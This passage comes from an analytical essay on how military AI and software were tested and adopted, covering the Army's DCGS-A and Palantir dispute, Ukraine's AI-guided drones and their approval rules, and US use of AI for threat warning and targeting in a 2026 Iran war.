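The Army's intelligence directorate, which oversaw DCGS-A, objected. On 12 May its chief information officer, Lynn Schnurr, e-mailed ATEC to complain about the recommendation for more servers. The next day ATEC's executive officer wrote that he was rescinding the report and would send her a draft of the new one, according to The Washington Times.

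The new version, dated 25 May, left out both recommendations and a paragraph praising Palantir's ability to search several databases at once. It moved the supervisor's criticism to a list of comments at the back. On 29 June the Army revoked the April report. The Washington Times reported that a senior enlisted soldier in Afghanistan then told recipients to destroy every copy and, if possible, to name anyone else who had received it.

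The Army had a reasonable objection to the April report. It later told TheBlaze, in *Questions submitted to the U.S. Army from 'For the Record'* (2014), that it had wanted the recommendations to be "in line with the report's purpose". The military blog GrogNews (2012) similarly argued that testers should say what a tool needs to do, not promote a particular product. A survey of one product's users was also a weak basis for a buying decision. But ATEC could have published a correction explaining this and kept the April version on file, whereas destroying the copies made an arguable correction look like a cover-up.

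Odierno ordered an investigation by Lieutenant General William Grisoli, who ran the Army's Office of Business Transformation. Grisoli found no "undue or improper influence" on ATEC and no intent to deceive anyone about Palantir. His 71-page report also described Schnurr's complaint and ATEC's reply, and Hunter said the conclusion did not fit this evidence. Grisoli may have been right about motives, because Schnurr could have honestly thought ATEC's original report was unfair. But the directorate responsible for a competing system was still able to complain privately and see a draft of the replacement. An investigation that one Army general ordered and another conducted was unlikely to reassure people who already distrusted the Army's review.

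In April 2013 General John Campbell told a Senate hearing that his son's brigade in the 82nd Airborne had asked for DCGS-A. According to Palantir's complaint, the brigade had asked for Palantir, and Campbell later said he had misspoken. Once operators believe that reviewers are protecting an existing program, they have little reason to listen even when the reviewers are right. Hunter had already dismissed one Army press conference as "damage-control", though it included a plausible warning about data sharing.

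### The Army's own system fails

ATEC also criticized DCGS-A. On 1 August 2012 its commander, Major General Genaro Dellarocco, sent Odierno a memo on field tests of a new version. Servers failed and needed restarting every 5.5 hours, and workstation operators had a failure every 10.8 hours of active use. Dellarocco expected the system to be less reliable in heavy fighting. He also called it "not survivable" against cyberattacks and urged the program's manager to warn units in Afghanistan.

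The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, agreed. Its *DCGS-A* (2012) rates the new version not effective, not suitable and not survivable. Most of the intelligence was classified Secret, but the tools for combining it were in a separate top-secret area. In the field test, guards and barbed wire stood between the two. A 2011 laboratory test had missed the problem because only a door separated them. The Army removed the top-secret part and fixed the critical security flaws, and the Pentagon approved the system for full deployment in December.

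These tests confirmed the soldiers' complaints about crashes and awkward software. They also found weaknesses to hacking, which soldiers would have struggled to notice.

### What the soldiers could judge

The soldiers in ATEC's survey could judge well whether Palantir was easy to learn, saved time and helped them prepare for missions, but they were much less able to judge its accuracy. An analyst can check a connection shown on the screen, but not a report that the software failed to import. A map missing a fifth of the reports may look as convincing as a complete one. Errors would endanger soldiers who took a route that the map showed as safe, and Afghans whom the software wrongly linked to a bomb.

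Palantir's complaint says use of its software "corresponded with" a significant improvement in finding and clearing bombs. It gives no figures there, and units may have changed their patrols or received other equipment at the same time.

Soldiers could also overlook problems with interoperability, the ability of systems to exchange data. Major General Stephen Fogarty, who headed the Army's intelligence command, said that once a brigade chose Palantir, its data was "not completely available" to other systems. The brigade might never notice, but a neighboring unit could miss a warning. Palantir disputed this, citing July 2013 slides in which the nonprofit research organization MITRE called its platform open and interoperable, though MITRE never issued a final report. A participant in a 2011 meeting told The New Republic that the Army had refused to give Palantir some of the government code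 it needed. If so, the Army was partly responsible for the problem.

A direct comparison could have settled much of this. Pentagon officials discussed one in December 2012, but DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2013) reports that DOT&E and the Army still had not agreed on what to test.

A May 2015 test of an improved DCGS-A at Fort Bliss, Texas, shows what such a comparison might have involved. Testers wrote ten story lines, such as the discovery of a bomb factory, and planted clues to them in a database with terabytes of other intelligence. They checked whether the unit's analysts found the clues and drew the right conclusions. The unit tracked enemy movements accurately but sometimes named the wrong enemy unit. Interviews alone would probably have missed these errors, because the analysts did not know the right answers.

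DOT&E rated this version effective, and suitable if the Army trained users intensively. Users with heavy workloads still had to reboot about every 20 hours. The office again rated the system not survivable, this time because of weaknesses in the Army networks it connected to.

### From outsider to supplier

When the Army sought a contractor to develop the next version of DCGS-A, Palantir protested to GAO that the terms excluded its existing product. GAO rejected the protest in May 2016. Palantir then sued in the Court of Federal Claims and won that autumn. A 1994 law requires agencies to find out whether a commercial product could meet their needs before they seek bids, and the court barred the Army from going ahead until it complied (Horn, 2016, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*). An appeals court upheld the order in September 2018 (summarized in Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United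 States*, 2018).

Neither court decided whether Palantir's software was accurate or secure. Federal News Network points out that the courts ordered the Army only to consider commercial products seriously, not to buy Palantir's.

By then the Army had begun replacing DCGS-A in stages. In 2018 it tested products from Palantir and Raytheon, an established defense contractor, and then chose Palantir's. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2019) reports that users found the new software easy to use and useful. The first phase produced too little data to compare the two products' performance, but other tests made up for this. Testers also found security flaws in Palantir's product, which the Army dealt with. MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley's data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence* puts the contract's potential value at more than $800 million over ten years. US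 forces used a later Palantir product, a targeting platform, in the 2026 Iran war.

In the next stage, Palantir was to supply a cloud-based store that would combine intelligence from hundreds of sources. The Army planned to test it in autumn 2022 using observations, surveys, interviews and screenshots. DOT&E refused to approve the plan because this evidence was "not adequate to determine the accuracy or completeness" of the resulting battlefield picture. ATEC's 2012 survey had also been inadequate for judging accuracy or completeness.

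The Army went ahead with a less formal test. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2023) reports signs that the analysis tools could work well with adequate data, but the system had trouble importing data from the required sources. Security testers found vulnerabilities that the Army said it had addressed, though it had not verified the fixes. Soldiers could already use the system, though the Army had not formally fielded it or completed an operational test.

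DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2022) called careful data management critical because the system relied on machine learning. The office had recommended since 2014 that the Army acquire automated tools to collect and analyze test data from systems like this one, but the Army still did not have them in 2023.

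## Ukraine: AI-guided drones developed with frontline units

In Ukraine, almost 700 military units can buy drones directly from manufacturers, whereas American brigades in Afghanistan had to ask headquarters for the software they wanted. Many Ukrainian soldiers know the engineers who build the drones, and when a crew reports a fault, the engineers can produce a new version within weeks. Some of the drones use AI to steer themselves into a target after Russian jamming cuts the pilot's signal.

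Ukraine still has formal checks for drones, but they mainly show whether a drone does what its maker promised. They show much less about rare errors or harm to civilians.

### Who wanted the drones

Ukrainian soldiers were using small drones well before their government had a good way to buy them. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that soldiers usually paid for drones themselves during the earlier war in the Donbas region, from 2014 to 2022. Senior officials preferred traditional equipment, and high prices and frequent losses limited enthusiasm even among the troops.

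After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, volunteers crowdfunded drones. The military's catalog had no name for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly through the drone's camera feed, so official buyers could not order them, according to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*.

The Delta data system probably also began with demand from below. CSIS traces it to Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that started it in 2016 and handed it to the defense ministry in 2023, although Kreps calls it a top-down program. Units chose Delta over an official rival, Dzvin, which entered service in 2022 and had few users.

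Pilots clearly wanted a way to get past jamming, but demand for AI was more mixed. Soldiers who spoke at Kyiv Defense Tech Week in spring 2026 thought AI was most useful for analyzing data, such as reconnaissance footage. Some vendors were selling full autonomy, but in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops lay out what defense companies get wrong—and right*, Captain Markiian Yatsyniak of the 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment calls any advertisement for a fully autonomous drone "a lie".

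### From a complaint to a new feature

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a common reason Ukrainian crews lose drones just before they hit. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within about 200–300 meters, so the pilot loses control during the final approach.

The crew might first take a problem to an engineer it already knows. Companies run workshops near the front, some of them in vans, where engineers can see how their drones perform. The crew can describe the problem without writing a technical specification, and the company works out a solution.

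The military's problems can also reach companies through Brave1, a government platform that connects the armed forces with technology firms and investors. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* dates its launch to April 2023, while CSIS dates it to July. Brave1 turns the problems into open calls and hackathons, and projects that pass a review by defense experts can get advice, testing and grants. By September 2024 it had awarded 299 grants worth $6.5 million, an average of about $22,000 each, so companies paid for most of the early development themselves.

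A company with a working prototype can apply online, through a service called Iron Range, to use a state test range. According to CSIS, it can test and refine its product this way and get approval for limited combat use within weeks. Soldiers with combat experience sit on the commissions that evaluate drones and have a decisive say in whether a drone is ready for purchase.

The product then needs codification, the official approval that gives it a supply code and lets units buy it. Units pay with money from the state or from local authorities. In December 2024 the government authorized direct transfers of 27 billion hryvnias, roughly $640 million, for units to spend on unmanned systems over 11 months. An online marketplace called DOT-Chain Defence began with a trial budget of 1 billion hryvnias for ten brigades. Units can use it to compare drones, order them from manufacturers and leave reviews,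 which could spread lessons between units, much as battle reports did in Foley's account of the German army.

The cycle then repeats, and drones often remain prototypes throughout their use, with upgrades as often as every month. The published timelines measure different things. CSIS cites research that found that it takes two months to get from a frontline need to a mass-produced FPV drone. CSIS itself estimates that acquiring a new system takes 18 months on average, or as little as six for small expendable ones, compared with about 11 years before the invasion. Yatsyniak said his regiment gives a promising product at least four or five months to prove itself and drops it if it fails.

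### What the AI does

The most common use of AI in small attack drones is guidance during the last stage of flight. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and flips a switch. In a system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then follows the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. The camera and computer cost about $50 to $100. The drone can lock on from outside the range of a local jammer, so it no longer needs a signal when it gets close.

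A person still chooses the target in such a system. CSIS reports that operators can override the autonomous functions, but only with a working radio link. Pilots using VGI-9, another widely used guidance system, also need the link to make small corrections after locking on. If jamming cuts the link and a civilian car then pulls up beside the target, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

Target recognition gives the software a larger role. The company ZIR makes a module about the size of a bar of soap that detects targets automatically and locks on from 1 km away. It can identify infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans, but it cannot determine from the type of vehicle whether the people inside are soldiers or civilians.

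The third use is navigation. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones compare camera images with stored satellite and terrain data to follow a route without GPS. These routes often have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defenses. The Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but a person mainly controls its final approach.

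These features were still uncommon in 2024. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones the country built.

### How firm are the success rates?

The best-known figure for the benefits of AI comes from interviews reported by CSIS. Interviewees from several military organizations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, but CSIS describes no trial that compared similar crews with and without the software.

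The size of the improvement depends on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. If the software raises everyone's success rate to 70–80%, a highly skilled pilot becomes about 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful, while an average pilot improves far more. The figures could also overstate the software's effect if the best units received the new drones first.

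CSIS also reports that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same evidence in another form, because a 12% success rate implies about eight drones per hit. A "success" may also mean hitting a tank without destroying it, since operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius".

Russian forces also adapt. Executives told CSIS in 2024 that Russia had once needed a month or more to counter a Ukrainian innovation but by then might need only two or three days. Success rates from that period may therefore not apply to drones used in 2026.

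An improvement is still plausible, because the software takes over when jamming, signal delays and nerves cause the most trouble. To measure the effect properly, a unit could keep the same crews, switch the guidance on or off at random for each mission, and count every launch. At $50 to $100 a module, the trial would cost little, but the crews would have to accept a lower chance of success on some missions.

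### The checks that remain

Early in the war, the government deliberately left military AI unregulated. CSIS reports that this let developers respond quickly to frontline needs. The Ministry of Digital Transformation, which handles AI policy, later published a white paper that ruled out proposing rules for AI in defense. When CSIS studied autonomy, Ukrainian law did not define an autonomous weapon.

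Officials had good reasons to leave AI out of the rules. Ukraine was fighting for survival, and they could hardly have written sensible rules in 2022 for products that did not yet exist. Drones still had to go through the same codification as other equipment, but because the rules did not cover AI, no office had a specific duty to find out how often a guidance system picked the wrong object.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of military equipment samples* describes how codification worked before the government changed the procedure in March 2026. The manufacturer wrote a test program, ran the tests and submitted a report with a record for each claimed characteristic. A military representative checked the design documents, and a temporary commission compared the test results with the claims. If the paperwork was complete, codification took no more than 10 days, according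 to the ministry's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. Ukrinform's *Over 140 new models of drones have been authorized for operation* reports that the ministry codified 60 drone models in 2023 and later more than 140 in under a year.

This procedure can catch a maker that exaggerates its drone's range, but it is less useful for finding faults that the maker never mentions. The commission can check a company's claim that its software can follow a vehicle at 80 km/h. But it may never learn how often the software switches to a different vehicle, because the published steps do not require an error rate.

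On 2 March 2026 the government loosened its codification checks. Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications, and they can get a product codified before the state has confirmed that it needs it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* says that a quality certificate from the manufacturer is enough for the purchase of drones and short-range jamming equipment. *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko, adds that the contractor takes full responsibility for safety.

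According to the ministry, the number of drone makers has grown from seven at the start of the full-scale invasion to more than 500. With so many companies, a maker whose drones keep crashing can lose business to competitors, but competition does much less to prevent a drone from sometimes hitting the wrong car. Holding the company responsible helps only if someone can trace the error to its software, which is harder because an attack drone usually destroys itself.

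A month later, a government resolution of 10 April 2026 created a formal route for testing in combat, according to Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. The ministry may buy a limited number of new products, including products without codification, and give them to selected units for "experimental combat use". A product can therefore reach combat before passing the ordinary approval process. A report then covers whether the product performed as claimed, whether it solved the military's problem, and whether the armed forces should adopt it. The evidence can include video, log files and intercepted radio messages.

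This was partly an attempt to bring order to how new products reached units, which had been haphazard. In UNN's *Ukraine launches new procurement model for defense innovations*, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the ministry had previously had no procedure for buying innovations to test with troops. Brave1 already had one workaround. Resilience Media's *Ukraine Lets NEXT Procure Innovative Tech Faster Under 2022 Martial Law Rules* (2025) reports that from October 2025 Brave1's experimental unit, NEXT, could buy technology for field trials without a standard tender.

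### Legal review

Ukraine has joined Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons under Article 36. As Buchan notes, this duty applies in war as well as in peace. The defense ministry's 2024 report on humanitarian law discusses legal review of new weapons, according to *Ukraine's New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (2025), an Articles of War piece by two of the ministry's legal officers. But the codification steps that the ministry publishes for manufacturers do not include a legal review, so any such review of new drones happens outside that published process.

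In *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), the humanitarian organization Geneva Call advises Ukrainian forces that an autonomous system should undergo a legal review, technical certification and a test of its emergency shutdown before it enters combat. The advice covers systems that can detect, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most lock-on drones fall outside that definition because the pilot selects the target, but Article 36 requires legal review of new weapons whether or not they are autonomous.

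Crews in the field can turn an FPV drone from a scout into a bomber or a flying bomb by swapping a few parts. Such a change may require a new legal review, according to Articles of War's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War*. A lawyer could reasonably approve a few standard configurations in advance, but reviewing every workshop's design would be nearly impossible.

### Products that did not work

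Early in the war, X2 drones made by the American company Skydio lost their connections in Ukraine because of Russian jamming, and the company's reputation suffered. Skydio had designed the X2 around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little electronic warfare. Its staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing the X10D, which resists jamming. Skydio has since shipped about 1,000 drones to the country.

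Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of Ukraine's armed forces, told CSIS that the country's own jamming also frequently interferes with its drones.

In 2026, soldiers were still complaining about equipment that did not work on arrival. Andrei Kushniarou, a battalion commander, told Euromaidan Press that many units had 20 or 25 types of ground robot and that "none of them are working from the box". Mykyta Puz, who works with technology companies for the Azov Corps, said units could not rely on steady supplies of equipment because of poor quality control. Most units have workshops to repair and modify what they receive.

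These workshops are a strength, but they also make any earlier check less reliable. A maker may test and certify one version of a drone while crews fly another with a different radio, battery or explosive. If each unit makes its own changes, a unit may learn very little about its own drones from a fault in another's.

Puz also described a proposed interceptor drone with such a wide wingspan that it would look on radar like a Shahed, the attack drone that Russia uses. Ukrainian air defenders would have shot it down. A soldier spotted this risk before the drone entered service, which is a good argument for involving operators early. It also shows how a machine that passes its own tests can fail when used alongside other weapons.

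### Is combat a good test?

In July 2025 Brave1 announced "Test in Ukraine", a program that offers combat testing to foreign companies. A company sends its product and trains Ukrainian users online, then soldiers try the product and report back. Ukraine gets early access to equipment, and the companies get evidence they could not get at home.

The case for this kind of testing is strong because, as with the MRAPs, a test range cannot fully reproduce an enemy who adapts or a tired pilot working under fire. The X2 met American requirements but still failed in Ukraine. A long series of tests can also become outdated if the enemy changes its jammers every few days. CSIS adds that American companies often wait six months to a year for access to a military range, where rules may prevent realistic jamming.

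Developers can also combine range tests with combat use, testing a drone against jamming before soldiers depend on it. In 2024 the American firm Shield AI took its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to a Ukrainian range, where it kept working despite seven powerful jammers. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 km into contested territory. It found a Russian air-defense battery and relayed the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. The military later ordered more than 200 drones from the company.

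But combat mostly tests whether a weapon works against the enemy. Although crews quickly notice when a drone misses a tank, they may not notice when it hits a civilian vehicle. The guidance software matters most after jamming has cut the video link, so unless a second drone films the strike, the crew may know only that its drone did not come back.

Unless someone is looking for errors, a clean combat record is weak evidence that a guidance module rarely hits wrong targets. In a hypothetical example, crews make 1,000 strikes with a module and record none on a wrong target. If they would notice every such error, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 30 wrong strikes if they used 10,000 drones. If they would notice only one error in ten, the upper limit rises to about 3%, or 300 wrong strikes.

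The evidence from Ukraine also suffers from survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that lasted. CSIS based its account of the drone industry on more than 50 interviews with soldiers, officials, companies and investors, and it wants the Pentagon to copy much of the Ukrainian system. Companies whose products are in use can give the most favorable accounts, and units drop products that fail within months. Kushniarou said that well-known units such as Azov and Khartia had nearly solved the problem of analyzing their own needs, while many brigades had no analysts at all. Feedback from the front may therefore come disproportionately from the units that use drones best.

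The official report on a combat trial could correct for some of this, but its three questions, as Asters summarises them, cover performance and usefulness, not civilian harm. Geneva Call's guidelines fill part of the gap by advising units to log every mission, store the video and check for civilian casualties afterwards. They also say that autonomous systems must stay out of densely populated areas except for imperative military necessity. Following the advice on record-keeping would give testers much better data, but busy drone crews have the same reasons to skip the paperwork as American soldiers had in Iraq.

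In a submission to the United Nations, the Ukrainian government warned that rushing underdeveloped AI into weapons, especially AI that identifies targets poorly, could increase civilian casualties. A reporter who spent time with drone units argues in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) that the race for autonomous weapons is already eroding the distinction between civilians and combatants. That commentary is more about the conduct of the war than software reliability, so it does not show how often AI guidance fails.

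Combat is probably the best test of whether a drone can get through jamming and hit a tank, but it is a poor way to check what the software does when a tank and a bus are close together. Testers could check that on a range or with recorded footage without delaying the drone for long.

### Kyiv takes back some control

By 2026 the government was trying to bring more order to the market it had opened. In March the National Agency on Corruption Prevention welcomed the defense ministry's new approach to buying drones. *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement following NAPC recommendations* explains that the ministry now defines requirements through technical specifications and spends most of its money on models with proven results. The agency hopes this will reduce lobbying for particular drones.

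The April rules on combat testing also grew out of concerns about corruption. NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026) reports that the first draft did not specify how officials should decide that an innovation was worth buying. The ministry changed the draft in response, and the final version allows it to add an innovation to its supply needs only after combat has confirmed that the innovation works.

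Some of this central control meets a frontline demand. Puz and other soldiers told Euromaidan Press that they needed standard, reliable equipment more than another similar FPV drone. The military also increasingly requires drones to share data with systems such as Delta. But a ministry that buys mainly proven models may be slower to notice a better one, so the units' own budgets still matter.

The Ukrainian government has tightened its control over what the state buys much more than its control over safety. In March it allowed drone makers to certify their own quality, and in April it wanted proof of performance. Both changes make it easier to buy large numbers of drones that work in combat, but neither assigns an independent tester to look for rare errors.

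Officials want AI to do more, and in 2026 the defense ministry set up a Defense Artificial Intelligence Center under Danylo Tsvok, formerly the government's top civilian AI official. He told the Associated Press that smart weapons could work together across a networked battlefield within three to five years. He expects wider use of autonomous interceptors and ground robots sooner, Gatopoulos and Arhirova report in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. Tsvok said the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy".

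The ministry's large collection of labeled photos and videos could also help with safety. Rules adopted on 12 March 2026 let approved companies train and test AI models on it without direct access to the underlying databases. Testers could use it to count how often a model mistakes a civilian car for a military one, or loses track of a truck when another vehicle passes in front of it. Asters lists quality assessment among the permitted uses but mentions no requirement in its summary that a model pass such a test before a unit uses it.

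## The 2026 Iran war: AI in targeting and threat warning

In its war with Iran, the US military used AI to warn aircrews about Iranian threats and to help choose targets, whereas in Ukraine AI mostly guides drones to targets their pilots have already chosen. The Iran war began on 28 February 2026 with joint US and Israeli operations, the American part of which was called Operation Epic Fury. Fighting eased with a ceasefire in April, though some strikes resumed within weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

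The warning tool came from an Air Force special operations team. The targeting platform, Maven Smart System, grew out of a project that Pentagon headquarters started in 2017.

### A warning in three seconds

Most public information about the warning tool comes from one answer at a Senate hearing on 12 May. Senator Elissa Slotkin asked special operations commanders how they were already using AI in war. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, described a small team he had set up for a different purpose. On the first day of the war, the team realized that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger.

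The United States already collected top-secret intelligence that could help these crews, but people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or to the ground station where a crew flies an MQ-9. The team automated the work with "AI bots" that lowered the classification to secret and delivered the intelligence two to three seconds after detection. The full exchange is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command* (2026).

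Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reported that crews had used the tool since the first day. Conley said only that the team recognized the danger that day, so the tool may have come a little later. Seck also wrote that nine crew members were using the bots, but in the transcript Conley said "MQ-9 crew".

This looks like bottom-up innovation, like the gun trucks. The team belonged to a command whose own aircraft were at risk, and Conley did not mention an order from above or a vendor. The evidence is one general's account, given while he was asking for a larger budget. *Statement for the Record* (Conley, 2026), his written testimony, lists other projects under the heading "tools our airmen asked for" but does not mention this one.

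### Humans on the loop

Conley said the team had put "humans on the loop instead of in the process the whole time". This means a person supervises the automated process and can step in, but doesn't have to approve each message before it goes out. Three seconds is too short for anyone to read a top-secret report, compare it with the bot's version and decide whether to release it. The supervisor can probably only notice a problem and stop the tool after some messages have gone out.

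One danger is wrong intelligence. A bot could give the wrong location for a missile launcher or leave out a warning that the original report was doubtful. A false alarm might send a crew away from troops who need it, or toward a different launcher. A missed threat could be worse, because crews who get used to fast warnings may assume they are safe when no warning appears.

The other danger is a leak. Intelligence is often top secret because its details would reveal how the United States obtained it, and a person who lowers the classification removes those details. If a bot leaves one in, many more people can see it. The crew is unlikely to notice, since the warning may still be correct and useful.

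Suppose the tool sends 2,000 messages a day and leaves a sensitive detail in one of every 1,000, which makes two leaks a day. A supervisor who checks a random 5% of messages afterwards would catch about one leak every ten days, after roughly 20 had gone out. These numbers are invented, but they show why occasional checks are a weak defense against rare errors in a fast system. A strict format would help more, because a message that can contain only the type, position and time of a threat has little room for other details. Conley did not describe the format.

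No safety review of the tool is on the public record. Software that moves data from a top-secret network to a secret one would ordinarily need a security authorization, and an official may have granted one in private. Conley mentioned no test or approval, and no senator asked about either, though several asked how to get new technology to troops faster. Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who leads the Army's special operations command, told them that his forces had made about two years of progress in five weeks of war. He partly credited a "lack of restrictions" on what they could do with their systems.

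Using the tool at once was probably reasonable, because the danger was immediate and crews would soon complain about bad warnings. The crews could not have found the leaks, but a security team outside Conley's command could have looked for them while the tool was running.

### How many aircraft did it save?

Conley told the senators that "we have data that indicates that we have saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days. He gave no number and did not describe the data.

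By that month the Air Force had lost 24 Reapers in the war, according to the Air Force Times (2026). The Congressional Research Service puts Reaper losses at 45 or more by mid-August, and lists 81 US aircraft of all types as lost or damaged by early October. There might have been more losses without the tool, so these figures don't refute Conley. A faster warning also would not have prevented some of the losses. For example, friendly fire destroyed three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and an Iranian attack damaged five tanker aircraft on the ground.

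Counting saved aircraft is hard because it depends on what would have happened without the warning. A crew that turns away from a launcher may count as a save, although the launcher might never have fired. The best evidence would come from comparing losses among crews with and without the tool on similar missions, but if every crew received it within days, there was no comparison group. Analysts could still use the tool's records to count how often a warning came before a launch and how often a launch came without one.

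Saving a Reaper also differs from saving a fighter because nobody is aboard. The military still had good reason to protect its Reapers, since one with a full set of sensors can cost up to $50 million and the maker closed the production line in 2025. Conley did not say how many of the aircraft he meant carried people.

### What Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began with drone video. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that analysts in 2017 often spent 16-hour days watching this video for small signs of a threat (Stanley, 2026). Maven's engineers thought AI models could search the video and alert analysts when something of interest appeared. The models worked, but analysts still had to move between eight unconnected screens. The engineers then worked alongside the users and built tools to fit how those users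 made decisions.

Palantir, whose software Army units had wanted in Afghanistan, supplies the wider platform, Maven Smart System. Its computer-vision models look for objects in satellite images, and radar data helps it detect and track movement, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. The platform combines the results with other intelligence so that a commander can see it all in one place. It also helps propose and prioritize targets. Officials say that people then decide what to strike.

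The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy are from 2024. The Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data published by Bloomberg, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. AI has improved so much since then that these figures are of little use in judging the models used in 2026, and newer public figures are hard to find.

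### Adding language models

By the start of the war, Maven also included language models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which ran the war, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A source familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude described a more limited role to The Independent, saying that it helped staff get through large numbers of intelligence reports but did not decide what to strike. Both accounts could be true, because a model that summarizes the reports and orders the target list can strongly influence a decision that a person formally makes.

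*The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports a court statement in which Stanley said that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had also helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days. Stanley did not explain what Grok did. The government filed the statement to support its bid to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centers, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

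Stanley's statement also seems to conflict with Kane and Chaudhry's account that, until 1 May, only one AI company had permission to put its frontier models on the Pentagon's most highly classified networks. The Pentagon then raised the number to eight, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. In March, Grok may have run on a less classified network or under a separate permission.

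The choice of model matters for safety review because Claude and Grok can make different mistakes with the same intelligence report. A test of one is therefore weak evidence about the other, even if both look the same on the analyst's screen. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon did not add enough testing facilities, staff or lawyers to keep up with the larger number of suppliers.

### Who wanted Maven?

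In September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. "Everybody wants this", he added, explaining that people sign up once they see how powerful it is (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

In May Stanley told Congress that the number of users had quadrupled to over 50,000, but if Mazol's January figure was right, the total had hardly changed since then. Stanley may have been counting from an earlier year, or the increase may have been among a smaller group, such as staff working on the war.

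Central Command's demand seems real. In 2024 its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, called Maven "exceptionally critical to our function". During the war the command asked for commercial data, and the Maven team added it within 24 hours. Stanley also reported an eight-fold rise in the data the AI processed each day. In the court statement he put use on the top-secret network at nearly two billion tokens a day, or about 1.5 billion words. Such heavy use in the middle of a war suggests that the staff found the system useful. The number of accounts would be weaker evidence, because a commander can order people to open them.

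Maven's spread to the rest of the military owed much more to headquarters. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Maven's contract to more than $1 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a permanent program by the end of the fiscal year. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider licensing arrangement for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October. Stanley wants to reach more than three million users.

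Some users may also have signed up for Maven only because it replaced their old software. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. So the total number of accounts is weak evidence of frontline demand, though the surge at Central Command is fairly good evidence.

### What 13,000 strikes can show

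US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with making this possible, and he told Congress that "the question now is not whether it works". In the same testimony he said the two systems had cut the time needed for targeting "from days into seconds" and the time needed to coordinate it from weeks to hours. These may be different steps in the process, and he gave no measurements for either.

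The claim about speed is plausible. Kane and Chaudhry write that the first day's pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets planners had prepared before the war. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same staff could have handled without AI.

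Even a good estimate would show only that the staff worked faster, not how many of the 13,000 targets were wrong or whether hitting so many did much to achieve the war's aims. A faster pace can help if the targets are right, but it increases the harm if a fixed share of them are wrong. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, 13,000 strikes would include 130 mistakes.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts go as high as 175. A Bloomberg investigation found that at least 123 of the dead were children (summarized in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

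President Trump at first blamed Iran. In March, according to Common Dreams, The New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake. By late September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

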